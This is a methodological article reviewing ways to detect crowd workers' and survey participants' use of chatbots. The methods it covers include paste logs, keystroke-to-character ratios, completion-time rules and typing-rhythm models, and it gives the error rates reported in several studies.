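When asked about AI use, nobody on Prolific admitted to any, but 38.8% of the MTurk participants who could paste did. The copy-and-paste rules had already flagged 89.5% of those, so the two measures largely identify the same people. However, someone who clicks at random may also click "yes". In a companion survey in the United States, Munzert and colleagues checked self-reports of looking up answers against tracking data and found them almost useless. The software caught four respondents looking up answers, and none of them admitted it. Eight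 others said they had used outside information, but the records contained no suspicious activity for six of them.

Two of the researchers also rated how likely each response was to be AI-written. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .718, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules had flagged 80% of the participants whom the raters suspected. The raters cleared 11 participants whom the rules had flagged, and suspected six whom the rules had cleared. Xu and Malkin expect human judgment to become less useful as chatbot users learn to ask for plainer text.

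The most persuasive support comes from two questions that began as attention checks. One asked whom the participant would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspects, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the 153 others. Among the others, 19% chose performers such as Taylor Swift, but only one suspect did. When the researchers asked several chatbots the same question, Leonardo and Ada Lovelace were among the common answers.

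The other question was "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most unflagged participants answered "round" or "a circle", while about 80% of flagged participants described a sphere. Of the flagged participants, 41.3% used more than one word, compared with 5.9% of unflagged participants.

MTurk and Prolific participants differ in age and background, but hardly enough to explain why six people chose Alan Turing as a dinner guest. The answers make it very likely that many of the flagged participants used a chatbot, but they are weaker evidence about any one person. Many people admire Leonardo, and 28.3% of the flagged participants named a relative, friend or other personal connection, compared with 39.9% of the others.

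Participants suspected of using a chatbot did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), even though all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some participants gave the open questions to a chatbot and clicked through the rest themselves without reading. A paste in the comment box may therefore be weak evidence of whether the worker or a chatbot chose the label beside it, though it probably means that the worker was not trying very hard.

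### Disabling paste and setting traps

A requester can disable pasting to keep workers from pasting in AI text. Of the researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had taken precautions, 32.3% had disabled pasting. In two Prolific studies from 2023, a ban on pasting reduced estimated AI use but did not eliminate it.

Xu and Malkin tested the measure on MTurk, with discouraging results. Low-quality responses, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies, made up 29.4% of the total. Keystroke data were missing entirely for 13.7% of participants. This happened in no other version of the survey, which suggests that some of these participants had interfered with the script. Some answers still looked AI-written, including a 72-word answer about dining with Ada Lovelace.

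The researchers suspected 27.5% of the group that could not paste of using AI, compared with 83.7% of the group that could, but they used different methods to identify suspects in each group. Disabling paste removed the best signal, so an unknown part of the drop is AI use that they could no longer detect, and the figures don't establish that the ban cut AI use by two thirds. In the group that could not paste, 31.4% said they had used AI, slightly fewer than the 38.8% among those who could.

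Xu and Malkin advise requesters to leave pasting enabled and record it. That also spares workers who have honest reasons to draft elsewhere. They add that a ban might work better on a platform with more conscientious participants, though a polite request may be enough for such participants.

Rilla and colleagues tried both approaches on Prolific, one after the other. In a pilot study, they only counted copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. In the preprint's introduction, they refer to "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but a count of clipboard actions can't support that claim. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), gives the figure as the share of participants who copied or pasted. It is best read as an upper bound on the share who pasted AI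 text, because it includes people who copied a question and pasted nothing, and people who pasted their own words. Some of the answers were obviously AI-written, such as abstract summaries of the study's instructions, but the researchers do not report how many.

For the main study, with about 1,000 participants, they disabled copying and pasting, logged the attempts and added three traps for automated participants:

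| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Copying and pasting disabled | 4.7% tried to copy or paste |
| reCAPTCHA v2, a checkbox test that sometimes adds a short puzzle | 0.2% failed |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores behaviour in the background from 0 to 1 | 2.7% scored below 0.7 |
| An instruction to mention hazelnut, in text that people could not see | 1.6% mentioned it |

The share of people who copied or pasted, or tried to, was about a tenth of the share in the pilot. Rilla and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, not an experiment, and several things had changed at once. The block may have discouraged people after a first attempt, and the visible bot checks may have deterred some who would otherwise have used a chatbot.

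The traps also gave different results. Of the 16 people who mentioned hazelnut, only two had low reCAPTCHA v3 scores. Hardly anyone would mention hazelnut by accident in an unrelated study, so the reCAPTCHA score probably missed most of the cases that the hidden text caught. A requester who used only one of these measures would have counted too few cases.

Even together, the four measures missed a few participants who had ignored the hidden text, had perfect reCAPTCHA scores and had never tried to copy or paste. Rilla and colleagues could identify them only because they submitted identical nonsensical answers.

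## Comparing keystrokes with the length of the answer

A paste log records only one way of entering ready-made text, so a requester can also check whether the worker pressed enough keys to type the finished answer. Typing a 600-character answer takes about 600 character keystrokes, and usually more, because people make mistakes and revise. If the log of a long answer contains only a few keystrokes, most of the text was entered some other way.

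### The keystroke ratio

The simplest version of this check divides one count by the other:

keystroke ratio = character keystrokes ÷ characters in the final answer

A character keystroke is a key press that adds a letter, digit, punctuation mark or space. Backspace, Shift, the arrow keys and the *v* in Control-V do not count. Typing researchers use a similar measure, keystrokes per character. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) defines it as the number of keystrokes divided by the number of characters produced, and notes that a higher value indicates more corrections.

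Here are two invented answers of 600 characters each:

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Character keystrokes | 690 | 40 |
| Keystroke ratio | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| Characters that did not come from single key presses | Possibly none | At least 560 |

Worker A's log looks like ordinary typing. The 90 extra keystrokes produced characters that the worker later removed. If the worker removed them one at a time, the log also contains 90 presses of Backspace, and counting those too would give a ratio of 780 ÷ 600 = 1.3. Two requesters can therefore compare their ratios only if they count the same keys.

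At least 560 of the 600 characters in worker B's answer (93%) were entered some way other than typing. This conclusion requires a complete log but no statistics. A ratio above 1 is much weaker evidence that the worker wrote the answer. It includes keystrokes for sentences that the worker later deleted, and it doesn't show whether the worker composed the text or copied it from another screen. Typing rhythm is the evidence to use for that distinction.

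The ratio is less stable for short answers. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, the median answer to one open question was 12 words for ordinary participants and 31 for suspected chatbot users. A 12-word answer has about 65 characters, so accepting one suggested word that saves ten key presses lowers the ratio by 0.15. In a 600-character answer, the same suggestion lowers it by less than 0.02. A requester can avoid many false alarms by flagging an answer only if it is also missing a minimum number of keystrokes, such as 100.

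Text copied from the task itself also lowers the ratio. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked Prolific workers to summarize medical abstracts like those in the earlier MTurk study. Five of the summaries that their classifier judged human shared more than half their text with the abstract. Suppose a worker copies 300 characters from the source and types the other 300 with 330 keystrokes. The ratio for the whole answer is 330 ÷ 600 = 0.55, which looks suspicious. If the requester first subtracts the copied text, the ratio rises to 330 ÷ 300 = 1.1 and no longer looks suspicious.

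### Ratios measured with and without AI

Appen, which sells human-made training data, has published a summary of an experiment on this question by two of its data scientists, Arjun Patel and Phoebe Liu. They had each crowd worker write in US English under three conditions: with no outside help, with search engines allowed, and with generative AI allowed. They also asked the workers to record their screens, which gives the study better ground truth than most.

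The median "keypress proportion" was 0.918 when workers had no tools and 0.374 when they could use AI. Workers who could use search engines fell in between, apparently because they mixed typing with copying. Workers allowed to use AI also deleted less and made more of their mouse movements outside the task window.

These results are in the expected direction, but they do not give requesters a cutoff. Appen's summary does not define the keypress proportion or give the number of workers. If the proportion is key presses divided by answer length, at least half of the unaided answers had a ratio below 1, so a rule that flagged every answer below 1 would have a false positive rate of at least 50%.

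A median of 0.374 would also mean that the typical worker with access to AI still typed a good deal. Some may have edited the model's text heavily, and others may not have used AI at all, since it was optional. The two medians do not show how much the groups overlapped, so they are not enough to calculate recall or a false positive rate. Appen calls the findings preliminary, and it has a commercial interest in showing that it can tell human data from AI data.

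### Replaying the keys

The ratio of keystrokes to characters does not reflect which keys the worker pressed. Suppose a worker submits the 19-character comment "Reply B is clearer." and the log contains 19 character keystrokes, so the ratio is exactly 1. But the logged keys, in order, spell "thanks for the task", which the worker typed in a feedback box further down the page. The requester's script counted every key press on the page. The logged keys do not include an *l*, so they cannot have produced the word "clearer".

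A closer check is to replay the keystrokes in order and see whether they could produce the submitted text. A program can do much of this. If the worker typed the whole answer without moving the cursor, every character of it should appear among the logged keystrokes in the right order. A person may have to judge the harder cases, where the worker went back to rewrite an earlier sentence.

A replay also helps to explain a low ratio, especially if the log includes the browser's input events. These four invented logs all belong to answers of 600 characters:

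| Character keystrokes | How the rest of the text arrived | Likely explanation |
|---:|---|---|
| 40, spelling the last sentence | One insertion of 560 characters | The worker pasted a text and added a sentence |
| 40, scattered through the answer | One insertion of about 600 characters | The worker pasted a text and edited it |
| 240, mostly the first letters of words | 90 insertions of about four characters each | The worker accepted suggested words, probably on a phone |
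| 0 | A series of phrases over several minutes | The worker dictated |

The last two workers may have written every word themselves. A requester who looked only at the ratio would have flagged both and considered the dictated answer the most suspicious of the four. The two pasted texts could also have come from the workers' own notes.

Zhang and colleagues designed their test of typing behaviour to allow for such tools. It flags unusually few keystrokes, unusually fast or even typing, and suspicious patterns of pasting, but passes patterns that fit autocomplete. None of their 211 supervised participants failed it, so the true false positive rate in that setting is probably below about 1.4%, the 95% upper limit. That is encouraging for people who type their answers into the box, but the rate may not hold for workers at home who paste from a word processor.

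### A keystroke tool on Prolific

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, applied both steps to real participants. It analysed three behavioural studies, rather than annotation tasks, run on Prolific between May and July 2025 with 928 participants in total.

A script in the survey flagged anyone who pasted text or whose keystroke count was unusually low for the length of the response. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final response by hand to check whether the participant could have typed it. They confirmed the flag for about 9% of all participants, or roughly 84 people, even though the studies had tried to deter cheating. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 7% to 11%.

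The automatic flags can be broad because a person reviews them and clears participants who pasted a word or two and typed the rest. However, the researchers reviewed only the flagged participants, so the 9% omits anyone who typed out a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it.

The confirmed participants differed from the others in three ways:

- They scored higher, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a participant 1.5 standard deviations above the average outscores about 93% of people.
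- They were more than twice as likely to share a geolocation with another participant, which may mean that they were hiding their real location behind a proxy server.
- Their answers on questionnaire scales were less consistent. A scale asks about the same trait in several ways, so the answers of an attentive person should mostly agree.

The higher scores are good evidence that many of these people had outside help, since dictating an answer or drafting it in another program would hardly raise a score that much. Greater care among people who draft elsewhere is an unlikely explanation, because careful people should also give consistent answers to questionnaires, and this group did not.

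The inconsistent questionnaires fit what Xu and Malkin suspected in their own survey, that some respondents gave the open questions to a chatbot and clicked through the rest. This could also explain why the respondents they suspected did worse on a multiple-choice question, while these participants scored higher.

In the researchers' simulations, undetected cheating at the level they found could shrink an experiment's measured effect by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. The effect shrinks because some answers come from a source that does not respond to the experimental treatment. If 9% of answers come from such a source, the average difference between the groups shrinks by roughly 9% for that reason alone.

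An experiment with two groups of about 98 people each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference shrinks by 10%, to 0.36, the chance falls to about 71%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 121 people per group, or 23% more. The simulated figure of up to 30% is somewhat higher, as it would be if the outsourced answers also added noise or reduced the effect slightly more.

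In annotation, the same loss would affect a requester who compares two groups of annotators or two versions of the instructions. The loss is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### AI assistance or some other source

The preprint of *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reported that about 9% of participants had "submitted AI-assisted responses". The published abstract gives the same figure but makes a weaker claim, that these participants' responses were "consistent with AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding".

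Replaying the keys can show that a participant did not type the submitted text into the box, but not who or what wrote it. A friend or another paid worker could have supplied the text, or the participant could have copied it from a website. Such explanations are plausible here because the shared geolocations would also fit one person operating several accounts and reusing the same answers.

Even the published wording hardly allows for innocent explanations. If participants draft their own answers in a word processor and paste them in, the manual comparison would still confirm the flag, because the logged keystrokes could not have produced the answers. Both abstracts also say that keystroke logging offers "verifiable evidence of cheating", which is too strong. The log verifies only that the text was not typed in, and whether that was cheating depends on where the text came from and what the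 study allowed.

Other figures for Prolific are lower. Xu and Malkin suspected five of 150 participants there (3.3%) at almost the same time, and three of the 200 Prolific participants tested by Zhang and colleagues (1.5%) failed the typing test. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different things. Xu and Malkin suspected only participants who pasted repeatedly or both copied and pasted, while Zhang and colleagues were looking for AI agents and may have passed people who pasted a chatbot's reply. The tasks also differed, and more people may seek help with a question that has a right answer than with one about their opinions.

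*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that published estimates of AI assistance in online research range from 0% to 35%, and that these estimates rest on self-reports or error-prone detection tools. The 9% figure is well inside that range. It is best read as an estimate of the share of participants who submitted text they had not typed, most of it probably from chatbots.

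### Answers that arrive too fast

A requester without a keystroke log may still know how long the worker took. Screening out people who finish unusually fast was common before chatbots existed, as Xu and Malkin point out. Veselovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for detecting AI use in their second Prolific study, which had 720 workers. They assumed that a worker could read at most 400 words a minute and type at most 80, which gives a minimum time for the task:

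minimum minutes = words in the source ÷ 400 + words in the answer ÷ 80

For a 400-word source and a 100-word answer, the minimum time is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 minutes. The rule flags anyone who finishes sooner.

The limit is generous for most people. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* describes a typing test with 168,000 participants, most of whom typed 30 to 60 words a minute. *How do people type on mobile devices?*, by Palin, Feit and colleagues, reports an average of 36.2 words a minute for 37,370 volunteers typing on phones. At that speed, typing 100 words takes about 2 minutes 46 seconds, not counting reading time. The phone volunteers were copying a given text, and composing normally takes longer.

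But people can type faster than 80 words a minute. Some in the Aalto test exceeded 120, and at that speed a worker who reads at 400 words a minute could finish in 1 minute 50 seconds. Workers may also skim the source. If they paste sentences from it and trim them, they type far fewer words than they submit. Prolific discourages researchers from adding their own typing-speed checks because, used alone, these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. The objection is sound, even though Prolific offers its own checks as the alternative.

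Veselovsky and colleagues combined the time rule with a search for traces of ChatGPT in pasted text, namely four extra line breaks that its website sometimes added. The two tests together flagged only 31 of the 720 workers, far fewer than their text classifier suggested. The table shows the three conditions in which the researchers made no request about AI use, with about 80 workers in each:

| Condition | Classifier's estimate of AI use | Flagged by time or ChatGPT traces |
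|---|---:|---:|
| No obstacle | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 2.6% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 1.2% |

If the classifier's estimates are roughly right, the two tests together had a recall of at most about 40% in the condition with no obstacle. With pasting disabled, the traces could hardly appear, so detection depended almost entirely on the time rule. It flagged about one worker, while the classifier's estimate implied that about 19 had used AI. The classifier also makes errors, but they would have to be enormous to explain that difference.

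The researchers say the tests have high precision and low recall, and treat the results as a lower bound on AI use. The table shows the low recall, but the high precision is mostly assumed. Only 11 of the 31 flagged workers said they had used AI, although the researchers had promised to pay them regardless of their answer. The other 20 may have lied, or some may have been flagged because they were fast, careless or working from copied source text.

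The rule misses most AI use because a chatbot rarely saves enough time to bring a worker below the minimum. The published version of the study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found that workers who admitted using AI took 21.9% less time than the others. At that rate, a task that normally takes ten minutes would take about 7 minutes 49 seconds, still far above the minimum. When the researchers disabled pasting or showed the abstract as an image, no measure of AI use was associated with a significant time saving.

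The rule works even less well for short annotation tasks. At 80 words a minute, a 50-word explanation takes 37.5 seconds to type and a 12-word comment takes nine. Hardly any worker could copy a question into a chatbot and bring back a reply in nine seconds, so the rule would flag almost nobody who used a chatbot for such a comment.

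## Typing rhythm: telling composition from transcription

Paste records and keystroke counts do not catch a worker who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it into the task page. Any sign of copying has to be in the timing of the keystrokes and the pattern of edits. People type differently when they are making up a text (composition) than when they are copying an existing one (transcription).

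Researchers call the study of typing patterns *keystroke dynamics*. Much of this work is about recognizing individuals by how they type, as a supplement to passwords. Researchers who want to detect transcription use the same kind of records to work out whether the typist was composing or transcribing.

### What should differ

Writing researchers divide composition into four processes: proposing an idea, putting it into words, typing the words and evaluating the result. Someone who composes at the keyboard moves back and forth among all four, and each affects the log. Planning produces long pauses, especially before a new sentence or clause. Once the words are ready, the writer types them in a quick burst. Evaluation leads to deletions, replacements and returns to earlier sentences.

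Someone who copies a text doesn't have to plan ideas and has little to check except typing errors. Copiers pause when they look back at the source, often in the middle or at the end of a word. Their deletions are short, and they rarely go back to add something. Paraphrasing falls between copying and composing, because the worker already has the ideas but has to find new words for them.

The usual features turn these expectations into numbers:

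| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean inter-key interval | The average time between one key press and the next |
| Variation | The standard deviation of those intervals |
| Pause share | Time spent in pauses, divided by total typing time |
| Burst length | The number of characters typed between two pauses |
| Revision rate | Deletions and insertions per 100 characters typed |

Requesters have to decide how long a gap between keystrokes must be to count as a pause. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) used two thresholds. The 0.2-second threshold excludes most of the time fingers need to move between keys, and the two-second threshold picks out pauses that usually involve planning or revision.

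Suppose a requester asks whether a chatbot's reply B is truthful, and two workers type "No. B lies." One makes up the comment, and the other copies it from a phone. These invented figures are the seconds before each key press after the first, leaving out the Shift key:

| Key | o | . | space | B | space | l | i | e | s | . |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Composing | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
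| Copying | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The composing worker's ten intervals add up to 5.00 seconds, so the mean is 5.00 ÷ 10 = 0.50 seconds. The copying worker's mean is 3.00 ÷ 10 = 0.30 seconds. With a threshold of two seconds, the composing worker's pause share is 2.40 ÷ 5.00 = 48%, and the copying worker's is zero.

Nearly all of this difference comes from one pause before the second sentence. Without it, the composing worker's mean would be 0.29 seconds. If that worker had planned the whole comment before typing, the two logs would look much more alike. Rhythm is therefore most useful in longer texts, where the typist has many occasions to pause.

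### Essays composed and copied on MTurk

Crossley and colleagues tested these expectations with crowd workers. Before ChatGPT's release, 4,992 MTurk workers each wrote an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes, without reference materials. The researchers selected 500 of the better essays, which averaged 365 words, to get texts comparable in quality to AI writing. Other workers later copied these essays word for word from a display next to the text box.

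The averages fit the theory well:

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pauses of two seconds or more | 79 | 67 |
| Total time in those pauses | 1,009 seconds | 508 seconds |
| Length of pauses before sentences | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Pauses inside words (0.2 seconds or more) | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

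Copiers paused for two seconds or more almost as often as writers did, but their pauses were shorter. The last row is roughly the inverse of the keystroke ratio. Writers typed about 121 characters for every 100 they kept, and copiers typed about 105. Both figures would pass a test for missing keystrokes.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on 70% of the essays, using 65 features, and tested them on the remaining 300. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 297 of the 300 correctly (99%). The other models scored 96% to 98%.

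The paper is inconsistent about the three errors, reporting one genuine essay misclassified as a copy in one place and two in another. Two is more likely, because only that count gives a test set with 150 essays of each kind, as the design requires. The false positive rate would then be 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 4.7%. The writers of those two essays had inserted almost nothing, and one had deleted nothing. They may have planned carefully and typed well, or they may have copied from somewhere, in which case the model classified their essays correctly.

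An accuracy of 99% probably overstates how well the method separates composing from copying. The writers and copiers were different people, recruited at different times. The writers had produced some of the best essays out of nearly 5,000, while the copiers had passed no test of writing skill. If good writers tend to be practised typists, the model could partly have learned to tell practised typists from others. The copiers often paused inside words, which unpractised typing would explain as well as glances at the source would.

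An older experiment that Crossley and colleagues describe had the same 36 people write emails and copy a fable, both about 650 characters long. A model distinguished the two with 78% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "email". The shorter texts and older models may both contribute to the gap between 78% and 99%. Still, a typical written annotation is closer in length to those emails than to a 365-word essay.

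### Copying and paraphrasing by the same people

Having the same people complete every condition removes the differences between groups. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 university students in Korea answer questions under three conditions: writing their own answers, paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers, and copying ChatGPT's answers word for word. Each condition had six questions, with answers of 100 to 120 words. The researchers supervised the sessions in person and checked that the paraphrases differed enough from the originals.

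They built models from two sets of features. *Temporal* features describe how long the typist held each key and the interval between particular pairs of keys. *Rhythmic* features describe pauses, bursts and deletions. The researchers tested every model on students whose typing was not in its training data. They also asked 18 fluent Korean speakers to classify answers from the text alone.

The table shows the share of each kind of answer classified correctly. The model figures are for XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

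| True origin | Temporal features | Rhythmic features | Human readers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own answer | 95.2% | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| Paraphrased from ChatGPT | 82.9% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| Copied from ChatGPT | 100% | 96.2% | 49.1% |

Copying was easy to detect, but paraphrasing was harder. The temporal model classified 15.2% of the paraphrased work as the student's own.

A requester who only wants to know whether AI was involved does not need a test to distinguish paraphrasing from copying. By that standard, the readers did surprisingly well with paraphrases. They attributed 79.6% of them to ChatGPT, whether as copies or paraphrases, compared with 84.8% for the temporal keystroke model. The model's main advantage was that it wrongly flagged far fewer genuine answers, 4.8% compared with the readers' 30.6%.

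However, the model classified each student's six answers from one condition together, a total of 600 to 720 words, while the readers classified single answers. The false positive rate of 4.8% applies to that combined text, and a requester should expect a higher rate for a single comment. Even with all six answers, the rhythmic model wrongly attributed 17.1% of genuine work to ChatGPT.

### New typists and new tasks

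A requester will usually want to judge workers whose typing the model has not seen, on a task that it has not seen either. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, measured how much each change matters. They combined four sets of data:

- **Stony Brook:** 196 MTurk workers wrote reviews and opinions of more than 100 words, then retyped texts of their own.
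- **Buffalo:** 157 people wrote freely and copied passages from a speech by Steve Jobs.
- **Transcribed:** 34 students answered questions unaided, then copied answers from ChatGPT.
- **Paraphrased:** 90 participants, most of them students on a course about language models, answered questions unaided, then paraphrased answers from ChatGPT.

The researchers compared two tree-based models with TypeNet, a neural network that others had developed to recognize people by their typing. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages:

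| Test | Tree-based models | TypeNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known typists | 97.5–98.2 | 77.4 |
| New typists | 97.0–97.2 | 68.5 |
| Known keyboard (Buffalo) | 97.2–99.1 | 73.3–83.5 |
| New keyboard (Buffalo) | 98.0–98.5 | 75.9–78.8 |
| Known topic (Stony Brook) | 78.9–81.6 | 84.5–85.7 |
| New topic (Stony Brook) | 80.2–82.4 | 67.0–76.3 |
| Known data set | 75.7–98.9 | 71.9–86.9 |
| New data set | 62.7–87.8 | 54.2–71.1 |

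The tree-based models scored nearly as well on new typists, keyboards and topics, but often much worse on a new data set. A new data set changes the people, the software, the questions and the kind of copying all at once. A requester who applies a published model to a crowd task makes a similar change.

Several of the F1 scores on new data are close to what a test would get by flagging every answer. If half the answers in a pool are AI-made, such a test has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. A tree-based model trained on the Stony Brook and Buffalo data had an F1 score of 72% on answers involving ChatGPT, but its two error rates were 94.9% and 1.0%, which means it put nearly every answer in the same category.

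The 97% for new typists also needs careful interpretation, because it is higher than the tree-based models' scores on three of the four data sets taken separately, including 75.7–76.4% on the paraphrased answers. The Buffalo data probably contributed most of the test cases. Everyone there copied from the same speech, which the models could have learned to recognize because they used features of the text, such as nouns per sentence and spelling mistakes, as well as timing.

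TypeNet did better on paraphrased answers, with 86.9%, but on a different task, estimating whether two typing samples came from the same condition. To use it on a worker, a requester would first need a sample that the worker had definitely composed.

In both data sets that involved ChatGPT, participants worked unaided in the first session and used it in the second, so practice or boredom could have contributed to the differences the models detected.

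Roh and colleagues examined unfamiliar tasks more directly by training models on easy questions, such as naming two historical figures, and testing them on harder ones, such as proposing a way to make public spaces more accessible. They also tried the reverse. The temporal models, which had done best on familiar questions, fell below 72% accuracy, while the rhythmic models stayed at 81–87%. Models based on pauses and revisions thus seem to handle new questions better than those based on the timing of particular keys, but the rhythmic models' higher false positive rate is a serious drawback.

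A writer's pauses and revisions vary from task to task. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing* cites work by Deane and Zhang in which only a few keystroke features were even moderately consistent when the same people wrote essays on different prompts. A worker's typing rhythm on one task is therefore an uncertain baseline for another.

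### Pauses before difficult words

How often people pause depends partly on how fast they type, so a slow typist may pause often while copying and a fast one may hardly pause while composing. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a measure that depends less on speed, which compares where the pauses occur with how difficult the text is at each point.

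The method scores the complexity of each word or part of a word, for example by how unexpected it is given the preceding words. It then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the lengths of the pauses before each item. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer pauses always came before more complex items, and 0 would mean no relation. In the comment "The reply misquotes the treaty", a person composing might pause before "misquotes", while someone copying has less reason to because the word is already on the screen.

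Condrey reports typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composition and below 0.15 for transcription. The two ranges come from different typing datasets, with different people and tasks. The transcription range draws partly on the Aalto typing test, in which volunteers copied text they were given. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the texts or the typists, and Condrey calls for a study in which the same people both compose and transcribe.

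The paper also tests a model with seven timing features on essays by 4,971 writers and reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83. This means the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of logs, one genuine and one faked, 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fakes covered four kinds of deception, from simple pasting to expert forgery, so the score does not measure how well the model catches a person who just retypes an answer. The two most useful features were general measures of how varied and how regular the intervals were, rather than the correlation with difficulty.

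Matching pauses to content is promising, but the evidence for it is still thin. It also needs a lot of text. Condrey calculates that the correlation between pauses and content would be a very reliable test for documents of more than 1,500 words, about 30 times the length of a 50-word annotation.

### Copying in a real exam

In almost all these experiments, researchers told participants to copy. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, instead used cases from the Duolingo English Test, a high-stakes online exam. Its writing task gives test takers 30 seconds to prepare and five minutes to type an answer, and the software blocks pasting. The researchers, who work for Duolingo, had 12,000 answers from sessions in which exam supervisors had confirmed the use of outside material. They compared these with 126,000 from sessions without any known violation.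 All the answers had at least 100 characters.

The researchers' best model was a neural network that received the timing, cursor position and general type of each key, but not which letter it was, so it couldn't recognize a particular text. Its AUC was 0.95, but when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught only 41% of the copied ones. A simpler model that used totals and averages caught 11–13%.

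Suppose 20 of 1,000 crowd answers are retyped AI text. A model with these error rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about ten honest answers, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

These results are probably the best guide to how well typing rhythm identifies copying outside the laboratory, but they are biased too. Cases were confirmed only if there was both video evidence and a positive result from a text classifier, so people who copied more discreetly are missing from them. Some of those people's answers may have been counted as honest. The model may therefore catch fewer than 41% of all copiers, and some of its apparent false positives may be real cases.

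### Errors across language groups

Crowd workers often write in a second language, and text classifiers are known to wrongly flag such writers' work as AI-generated. A model that ignores the words avoids that problem, but it may still treat groups differently if they type differently.

Niu and colleagues compared false positive rates by region, with the overall threshold set at 1%:

| Region of the test taker | Honest answers wrongly flagged |
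|---|---:|
| Eastern Asia | 2.79% |
| Southern Asia | 1.49% |
| Western Asia | 0.50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.49% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.32% |
| South-eastern Asia | 0.31% |
| Northern America | 0.23% |

The paper describes the differences as small, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio matters more to the people accused. An honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America. Undetected cheating may explain part of the gap if it is more common in some regions. The figures also can't show whether the model is unfair to second-language writers in general, because they compare regions rather than languages, and most people who take an English proficiency exam are second-language writers.

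A 2024 study of writing assessments by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Condrey, is more reassuring. It found negligible differences between demographic groups in most comparisons and small ones between men and women. Those findings are about the study's own models and test takers, so a requester with a different model and workforce would have to check again.

Condrey also warns that second-language writers may hesitate over difficult words even while copying, which would make copied text look composed. This error helps the worker, unlike the false positives in the Duolingo data. People with motor impairments, older people, and those who write with a screen reader or an input method for Japanese may have unusual timing for reasons unrelated to authorship. Comparing each worker's timing with their own baseline would help, if the baseline comes from a similar task and device.

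Human review does not automatically correct such errors. Belzak, Niu and Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, planted fake copy-typing alerts in real exam sessions without telling the supervisors who reviewed them. The supervisors could recognize false alerts, but they also showed confirmation bias, and their judgments differed by the test taker's nationality.

### Short answers on crowd platforms

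Two of the data sets come from MTurk, so this research already includes crowd workers. Annotation differs from these studies more in the kind of text. Mehta and colleagues' tree-based models used windows of 1,000 keystrokes, while a 50-word explanation takes about 300. Such an explanation may have only two or three sentences, and so only one or two pauses between sentences. A 12-word comment may have none. With so few pauses, a single interruption can greatly change the average.

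A requester can pool the keystroke logs from several answers by the same worker, as Roh and colleagues did with six. This works best if the worker either always or never copies. If a worker copies two answers out of six, the four honest ones make the copying harder to detect in the pooled log. The same problem arises within a single answer when a worker composes the opening and copies the rest.

Annotators can also do much of their thinking before they type. Someone comparing two long chatbot replies may spend five minutes reading and forming a judgment, then type the explanation in one go. Another worker who has done a hundred similar items may have standard phrases for the common faults. Both are honest, but their typing has few planning pauses and few revisions, much like transcription. None of the experiments included experienced annotators doing repetitive work, so we do not know how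 often a model would flag them.

The experiments also differ from crowd work in the devices and writing tools used. Crossley and colleagues required a computer with a keyboard, and Mehta and colleagues had participants in the paraphrasing experiment switch off auto-correct and grammar tools. Many crowd workers use such tools, and some type on phones. A requester should test a model from these experiments on phones before applying it to phone users.

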